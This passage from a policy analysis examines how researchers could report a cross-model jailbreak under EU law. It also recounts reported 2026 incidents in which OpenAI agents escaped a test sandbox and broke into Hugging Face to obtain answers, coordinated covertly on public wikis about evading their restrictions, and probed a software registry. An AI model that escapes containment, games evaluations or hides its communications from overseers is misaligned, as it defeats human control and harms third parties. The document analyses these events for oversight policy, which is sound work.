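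The panel has no form for outsiders, but the Commission must publish members' names, CVs and declarations of interest, so the researcher can find a suitable member and write to them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the panel's rules, allows members to start preparing an alert on their own initiative at any time. An alert must name a contact point at the provider, describe the facts and the reasons for the alert, and include anything else the panel considers relevant. The researcher's success rates and a chemist's opinion of the answers would supply most of this.

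The member would then have to persuade at least half the panel, because an alert needs a simple majority of all members (31 if every seat is filled). That may be easier with a silence procedure, which the panel's rules of procedure are also meant to cover and in which a proposal normally passes unless members object. The nerve-agent wording has a good chance of meeting the legal test, since anyone in the EU can use the four models and the possible harm is specific. The Polish medical advice would be harder to present as a risk "at Union level", even though it may already be hurting people.

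Panel members can also collect evidence. If three of them ask, the chair may request a hearing with stakeholders. The Commission has to publish who took part and what they concluded, so a hearing would be better suited to general evidence that jailbreaks transfer between companies' models than to an unfixed jailbreak. With the support of a third of the panel, a member in charge of a panel task can also propose that the Commission request information from a provider. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. The request could show when a company received the researcher's message and what it did next.

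A researcher who writes to a panel member can't use the secure interface that the AI Office provides for the panel's alerts, so keeping the report secret is a practical problem. The researcher should therefore describe the flaw in the first message and withhold the wording until the member can arrange a safe way to receive it.

There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert. The Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, does not mention one. This is weak evidence, because the Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but the publication requirement does not mention alerts. The panel has discussed incidents, and held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members met in person for the first time on 23 November.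 The rules set no deadline for turning a member's concern into an alert.

An alert does not oblige the AI Office to act. The Act's recital 163, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", but under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers. It has to tell the AI Board about any measure it takes, but does not have to tell the researcher.

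### What the AI Office can do with a report

The researcher could also write directly to the AI Office, which can use its powers over model providers without a complaint or an alert. Article 89(1) allows it to take the actions necessary to monitor compliance, and under Article 91 the Commission may request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model, after consulting the AI Board, when the information it has gathered is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from the panel. An alert is therefore the typical reason for an evaluation but not a requirement. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or to its source code, and any outside experts it appoints must meet the same requirements for expertise and independence as panel members. If an evaluation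 raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to mitigate the risk and, where necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

AI Office staff could check the nerve-agent wording with little more than four ordinary accounts and a chemist. The formal powers would matter for questions only the company can answer, such as whether it had received earlier reports, how many users had tried the same wording, and whether its Model Report still described its safeguards accurately.

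Outside reports could also make up for a weakness in the AI Office's supervision. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. A reproducible jailbreak is an easy way to test a company's claim that its model refuses dangerous requests. The Omnibus now requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it doesn't guarantee any particular number of staff.

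The AI Office owes very little to a person who writes to it. Under the EU treaties, citizens may write to the Commission in any official EU language and get an answer in that language, but the answer need not explain what the Commission did. If the AI Office opens proceedings, Article 94 gives procedural rights to the provider and none to the researcher. By contrast, when the European Data Protection Supervisor considers fining an EU institution, Article 100 requires it to involve any complainants closely in the proceedings. Legislators could have given people who report model providers a similar role, though companies' trade secrets would limit what they could see.

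### How EU law treats software vulnerabilities

Someone who finds a vulnerability in ordinary software can report it to a public body. Article 12 of the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law for organisations, requires each member state to appoint one of its computer security incident response teams as a coordinator. Anyone may report a vulnerability to the coordinator, anonymously on request. The coordinator identifies and contacts the affected companies, helps the person who reported the vulnerability, negotiates when to publish it, and manages vulnerabilities that affect several organisations. The nerve-agent researcher needs someone to do most of the same things.

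Whether the coordinator would accept the wording depends on two linked definitions. NIS2 defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in an information technology product or service that a "cyber threat" can exploit. A chatbot is plainly such a service, and a model is probably at least a component of one. EU law defines a cyber threat as something that could harm network and information systems, their users "and other persons". Read literally, this definition could include a poisoner who uses a flaw in a chatbot to harm people who have never used it.

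The better reading is narrower. The directive exists to protect networks and information systems, and the poisoner's conversation does not damage one, expose its data or interrupt its service. Prompt injection, or a jailbreak that makes an AI agent leak its user's emails, would count as a vulnerability much more easily. A coordinator could still choose to help with a report about the nerve-agent wording, since NIS2 sets minimum rules and member states may go further. But the researcher could get a different answer in each country, and many member states were late in putting the directive into national law.

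The Cyber Resilience Act places duties on the makers of products with digital elements, such as software, phones and connected toys. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must warn the national coordinator and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. It must send more detail within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy and an address for reports, and the Act will let anyone report vulnerabilities voluntarily.

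The Cyber Resilience Act fits AI models awkwardly. A chatbot app on a phone is a product with digital elements, and the remote computing it needs to work, including the model, is probably part of that product. The same chatbot in a web browser is more likely to be a pure online service, which the Act generally leaves to NIS2. The same wording could therefore fall under different laws if the researcher used it in one company's app and on another company's website. The Act defines software as computer code, so downloadable weights, which are files of learned numbers, may not qualify. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

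The researcher's discovery would not trigger a report even for a phone app. A vulnerability is "actively exploited" only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in somebody's system without the owner's permission, so good-faith testing does not count. Like NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act also emphasizes protecting systems and data, so a company could reasonably argue that the nerve-agent wording is not a vulnerability.

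The Omnibus does not close this gap. Its recital 19 describes the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act as complementary, but the only link it adds, in Article 42, concerns high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, these systems count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if they meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements. There is no equivalent provision for general-purpose models.

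### What a counterpart for AI would need

The table compares what someone who finds a software vulnerability and the nerve-agent researcher can each expect, and suggests the smallest step that would close each gap.

| What the finder needs | Software vulnerability | Flaw in a model | Smallest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public body that takes the report | National coordinator | No channel for outsiders, only a letter to the AI Office or a panel member | A decision by the AI Office to open an inbox |
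| Anonymity | On request | Only for people connected to a provider | The same decision |
| Somebody to contact several companies and agree on timing | National coordinator | Voluntary help from CERT/CC | An agreement between the AI Office and signatories |
| A company policy for receiving reports | Compulsory for covered products from December 2027 | Partial promises by signatories | New law for non-signatories |
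| Protection from lawsuits and prosecution | Depends on national law and policy | A promise to some evaluators, plus national law | New law |

The AI Office could provide the first three without an amendment. Its monitoring power under Article 89(1) is broad enough for it to accept information from anyone, as long as it does not call the channel a complaints procedure under Article 85. It could publish a form, offer a secure way to send dangerous material, acknowledge each report and pass it to the companies concerned. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 expressly leave room for authorities to exchange information and issue warnings, so they should not prevent the AI Office from warning one company about a flaw found in another's model.

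The AI Office's small evaluation unit could limit the number of reports by accepting only those that describe a reproducible flaw, include figures on how often it occurs, and relate to one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. A report about the Polish medical advice would then have to go elsewhere, perhaps to health regulators.

It is less clear whether the AI Office should coordinate disclosure itself, since it can fine the companies involved. The national coordinators under NIS2 already manage disclosure between companies, but they have more expertise in servers than in chemistry, and the 27 of them could reach different conclusions about what counts as a flaw. The AI Office could take reports from researchers and hand the negotiations to a coordinator such as CERT/CC or ENISA, if the coordinator agreed. It would reserve its enforcement powers for companies that failed to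 respond.

It would take legislation, not guidance, to add to the duties of non-signatories such as Meta or to protect researchers from lawsuits or prosecution. Extending Article 85 to general-purpose models would be a short amendment, but it would help only people who could identify an infringement. A right to report flaws, modelled on Article 12 of NIS2, would suit researchers better.

Legislators could also borrow a threshold from the Cyber Resilience Act that falls between "any flaw" and "serious harm". Under a similar rule, a provider would have to tell the AI Office when it had reliable evidence that someone had maliciously used a jailbreak to get help with one of the four risks, even if nobody had been hurt. Providers would have to report the poisoner's successful conversation, but reporting the researcher's own test would remain voluntary.

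## Two OpenAI incidents of 2026 and who brought them to light

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how news of a model's misbehaviour reaches the authorities. In July, models under test broke into another company's servers, and that company announced the break-in before OpenAI did. In May and June, OpenAI's agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own) left thousands of posts on a German website, and outside researchers found the posts by searching the web. Both incidents had already happened, whereas the nerve-agent researcher wants to report a weakness that nobody has exploited. The cases are therefore good evidence of how OpenAI and the AI Office respond to outsiders' discoveries, but weaker evidence of how either would respond to a jailbreak.

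### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI said its own models were the source. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the test behind the breach. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox without internet access. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

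Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) dates the intrusion to 9 July, a week before Hugging Face announced it and 12 days before OpenAI did. Unlike an unused jailbreak, a break-in has a victim with a strong reason to report it.

OpenAI had its own warnings, which Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, compiled in a letter of 2 September from published reports on the incident. Agents first crossed the boundary between OpenAI's systems and the internet on 26 May. The company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the evaluations continued both times. Roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board they improvised on OpenAI's infrastructure, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

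Casar also objected to the limits on the outside investigation. OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, six days of supervised access to material from 26 June to 13 July. They could not investigate the agents' use of message boards in May. The Code sets no minimum period for investigating an incident.

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the break-in, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. The brief adds that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident or routine sharing of its lessons among developers.

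### How the wiki posts came to light

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, to exchange answers to test questions and advice on getting round their restrictions. The site had seen only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. The researchers who found the posts think OpenAI had allowed the agents to read the web but not to write on it, and that the agents discovered some old wikis let them write anyway.

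Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) names four researchers, though many press reports mention two. They are Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale; Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader who now does AI research; Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop; and Spencer Kitts. They came across the wiki in late August while searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agent activity, and Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, stresses that nobody had tipped them off and that they were not auditing OpenAI's systems.

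They had only the posts and some public server logs as evidence. Seetharaman and Satter, the Reuters journalists who broke the story, report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half the agents had given themselves names suggesting a link to OpenAI. Much of the activity came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees visited the site repeatedly after the episode. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

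The researchers gave their report exclusively to Reuters. OpenAI asked to see it before publication, but both Reuters and the researchers refused. The findings came out on 4 September, and a Commission spokesperson commented on them on 7 September. There is no public sign that the researchers wrote to OpenAI or the AI Office beforehand, so they appear not to have used any channel that the Code mentions.

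This was the reverse of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the company first and the public later. That order is mainly meant to give the company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. Here the researchers were exposing a past incident that OpenAI had kept quiet about, so early notice would mostly have given the company time to prepare its answer. The usual reason for caution still applied to some details, and the researchers published a redacted version because of material in the original server logs. The nerve-agent researcher is in a different position, because publishing the wording before the four companies had fixed their models could help a poisoner.

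### What OpenAI already knew

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki posts weeks before 4 September and kept quiet about them while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. Four people said some of the company's investigators had wanted to look more widely at such activity but had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation.

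*OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's public response did not mention when the company had learned of the posts. OpenAI described them as a case of misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions, and argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such cases. Casar's letter quotes a footnote from OpenAI's 31 August reply to him, in which the company acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them. The footnote may refer to the wiki.

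If the Reuters sources are right, OpenAI had already discovered what the researchers found, and the researchers made it public. However, OpenAI had been slow to notice. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked the company how its agents could have posted covert messages on public websites for several weeks without anyone noticing. Four people without access to OpenAI's systems found the posts by something close to monitoring public forums, one of the example methods listed in Measure 3.5 of the Code.

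The wiki's moderator had noticed even earlier and began deleting the agents' pages in June. On 19 June, almost three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, one agent warned the others about the deletions. The moderator could have guessed which company to write to from account names such as "OpenAIResearcher", but it is not known whether the moderator wrote to anyone.

Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis. He told Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, that OpenAI had not contacted him, and he declined to say whether he had contacted the authorities. If he had wanted to tell the AI Office, he would have had the same trouble as the nerve-agent researcher, because none of the Office's forms suits an outsider with this kind of report.

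An early report from the moderator might have made no difference. OpenAI says the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face, and it let its evaluations continue even after its own security systems had raised the alarm twice. It would probably have given an email from a hobbyist less weight than those alarms. But a copy sent to a public authority would at least have left a dated record outside the company.

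### How many posts and how many sites

Published counts of the agents' messages range from 15,000 to 20,000:

| Count | What it covers | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15,000 | Agents' edits on DseWiki | Seetharaman and Satter |
| Nearly 17,000 | Edits on DseWiki identified as the agents' | ICT Business |
| About 18,000 | Posts or messages on DseWiki | Ars Technica and ICT Business |
| Nearly 20,000 | Messages on "public websites" | Senator Blumenthal's office |

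These figures are mostly compatible. The first is a minimum that the researchers gave Reuters. An edit is one saved change to a page and may contain several messages, which could explain why there are more posts than edits. The Senate figure refers to websites in the plural, so it may include posts elsewhere. About 18,000 posts is the best estimate for the wiki alone.

The number of agents is harder to establish. The posts carry about 3,700 different names, but the agents chose their own names, and one agent could have used several. Ars Technica reported that the activity lasted six weeks, while Nolan reported roughly two months.

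Estimates of the number of other sites vary more, because investigators used different standards of proof. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed there were more than ten. The sites included a chemistry wiki for high-school students and link shorteners run by two universities. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most of the finds were small, often a handful of posts, and that volunteers could not trace most of the new sites to any company.

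These further discoveries depended on publication and would not have followed from a private report to OpenAI. Within hours of the first report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Others matched identical strings of text, or looked for the obscure questions the agents had been working on, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. This advantage of publishing applies better to traces of past behaviour than to a jailbreak, where the people who repeat the search may include attackers.

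### What OpenAI told the AI Office

On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that OpenAI had sent an incident report. Reuters, in *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, and the Belga agency, in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), both understood him to mean a report on the wiki.

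Euractiv, a news outlet that covers EU policy, disagrees, reporting in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September) that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in but not of the wiki.

In The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), AFP quoted Regnier as saying, "We have indeed received an incident report." He was talking about the wiki, so the agencies' reading is the more natural one, but the quote does not identify the report, and he might have meant the one on Hugging Face. The Commission has not published either document.

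Even if OpenAI did report the wiki incident, the date is not public, and Regnier would not give one. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* treats timing as the central question, because Article 55 requires reports without undue delay. A report sent in August would suggest that OpenAI told the regulator but not the public. If it arrived after 4 September, the researchers probably prompted it. Larsen told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the incident immediately.

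A third case came out a week after the wiki. Independent researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and had tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report.

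Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly, reporting the break-in with a clear victim but not lesser cases. This explanation fits if OpenAI never reported the wiki case. If it did, its silence about RubyGems is harder to explain, unless it thinks the researchers' account is wrong.

OpenAI's reports to other governments have also been slow. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), it waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and then did so by emailing an inbox for the general public. OpenAI has apologised for how it handled the case. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal*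 asked.

In mid-September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment faster and disclosed several more cases alongside it. Because the framework is its own, OpenAI decides what it covers.

### Whether the events were serious incidents

Neither case fits easily into the definition in Article 3(49). The Hugging Face break-in did not kill or injure anyone, and there is no sign that it disrupted critical infrastructure. Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. According to Casar's letter, the agents took data and credentials, but it is doubtful whether this amounts to serious harm to property.

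The Code provides the better argument for a duty to report. OpenAI has signed it, and Measure 9.3 sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission also counts such breaches as serious incidents, but only in non-binding guidance. A company that had not signed the Code could therefore argue that it did not have to report the same attack.

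Bastians and Herbosch conclude in the legal publication Lawfare that the Hugging Face incident was reportable. Fischer and Presta link to their article to support the opposite view, that the Act's definition arguably would not cover the attack. The disagreement is easier to understand if one separates that definition, which fits the incident poorly, from the wider reading that the Commission and the Code support.

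The wiki is a weaker case. The site's operator spent hours cleaning up, but the site survived, and Satter and Seetharaman describe the behaviour as short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, argues that the incident fell below the Act's threshold and therefore doubts that OpenAI owed a report on it. However, Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting senior research fellow at King's College London, considers the agents' efforts to tamper with the site an attempted hack, which OpenAI disputes. Even if he is right, an unsuccessful attempt on a dormant hobby site is hardly a "serious" breach.

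Whether OpenAI was late also depends on the classification. If the posts were a serious incident and officials knew about them weeks before 4 September, a five-day deadline had long passed, and the 15-day deadline for serious harm to property may have passed too. But a company that had classified the posts as misalignment would argue that it was never aware of a serious incident, so no reporting period had begun.

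The wiki posts were evidence of a flaw in the ordinary sense. They showed that the agents would look for ways round a restriction and share what they found, which is worth knowing before a more capable model does the same to a hospital. GovAI's brief recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses, which might have covered the wiki. None of its seven recommendations would create a channel for outsiders to report flaws, although the brief credits independent researchers with uncovering some of the incidents.

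American law would not have produced a report either. California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold. Arnold and Llerena explain that this was predictable because every category of incident requires harm except the one for models that deceive their developer. It is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just used every means available to complete their task. That category also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is even harder to show.

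Their broader objection is that these laws require companies to establish, before reporting, facts that only an investigation could uncover. The Code partly avoids this because a reasonable suspicion is enough for a first report, but a signatory still has to recognise the harm as one of the listed kinds.

### Models that are still in testing

Another dispute is whether the Act applies to unreleased models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems or models before they go on the market or into service. Lawyers cited by Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, think this exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

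The text gives the lawyers a good deal of support. The exclusion covers "any" such activity, and the Hugging Face evaluation was an internal test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On this reading, a provider owes no duties under Article 55 for an unreleased model, however dangerous it may be.

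One reply is that the exemption stops when a model goes on the market. The agents in the Hugging Face case ran partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, so if OpenAI was already offering that model in the EU, testing it again with its filters switched off was not activity "prior to" its release. This is the simplest argument for applying the Act to the break-in, but it depends on a released model having taken part.

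Another reply is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached Hugging Face's real servers. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI intended its agents to stay in a sandbox, so it can argue that their escape was an accident during a laboratory test. Oddly, under that argument a company that planned a careful real-world trial would have more duties than one whose agents escaped by mistake.

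Recital 115 is more helpful to the AI Office, because it calls for a report when a model's "development" causes a serious incident. Mentioning development would be strange if nothing before release counted. But a recital cannot override an article, and "development" could refer to further work on a model already on sale.

The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models suggest that an experimental version of a released model would be covered, because they treat everything a provider develops from the same large training run as one model. A model from a new training run would still fall outside until its release. It is not public whether the unreleased model in the Hugging Face case shared a training run with a released one. It is also unclear which model ran the agents on the wiki, so no one can confidently apply the exemption to that case.

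Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not be reportable even though this one was. Suppose, for example, that agents built entirely on a new, unreleased model escape from a test and spend a month inside a company's servers, reading files without damaging anything. The provider could argue both that the exemption applies and that no listed harm occurred. If it had not signed the Code, the AI Office would have little with which to counter either argument.

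In their Lawfare article, Arnold and Llerena explain why such cases may become more common. Developers are often the first to use their most capable models, and they may run them with fewer safeguards, especially when measuring how dangerous a model can be. If the gap between internal and public models grows, a law that applies from release will cover less of what matters. Arnold and Llerena would require reports on non-public models, and GovAI would include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

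The exemption matters less to the nerve-agent researcher, who has ordinary accounts and can test only released models. An outsider is likely to come across an unreleased model only when it leaves traces in public, as may have happened on the wiki.

### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, eleven days before the wiki story broke. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told the Scientific Panel that these requests had gone to the providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

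Meanwhile, the Commission's tone had hardened. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reported on 9 September that members of the European Parliament wanted the AI Office to use its new powers instead of letting companies report on themselves. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), Regnier said two days later that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

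On 14 October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer, the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient. The requests may have been part of the August round, but the order of events suggests they were a follow-up.

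A request for information is not an accusation that a company broke the law, although press reports call this one an investigation. Its main advantage over voluntary documents is that the Commission can fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The request can also cover the months before enforcement began in August 2026. A provider that relies on the research exemption might dispute the AI Office's right to ask about a test. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta considered it unresolved whether OpenAI had been required to report on Hugging Face at all.

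The topics Virkkunen listed do not include how companies handle reports from outsiders. The AI Office could ask about this without settling any of the legal disputes, because monitoring already covers it. It could ask OpenAI whether anyone outside the company had written to it before September about strange posts on a wiki, and what happened to any such message.
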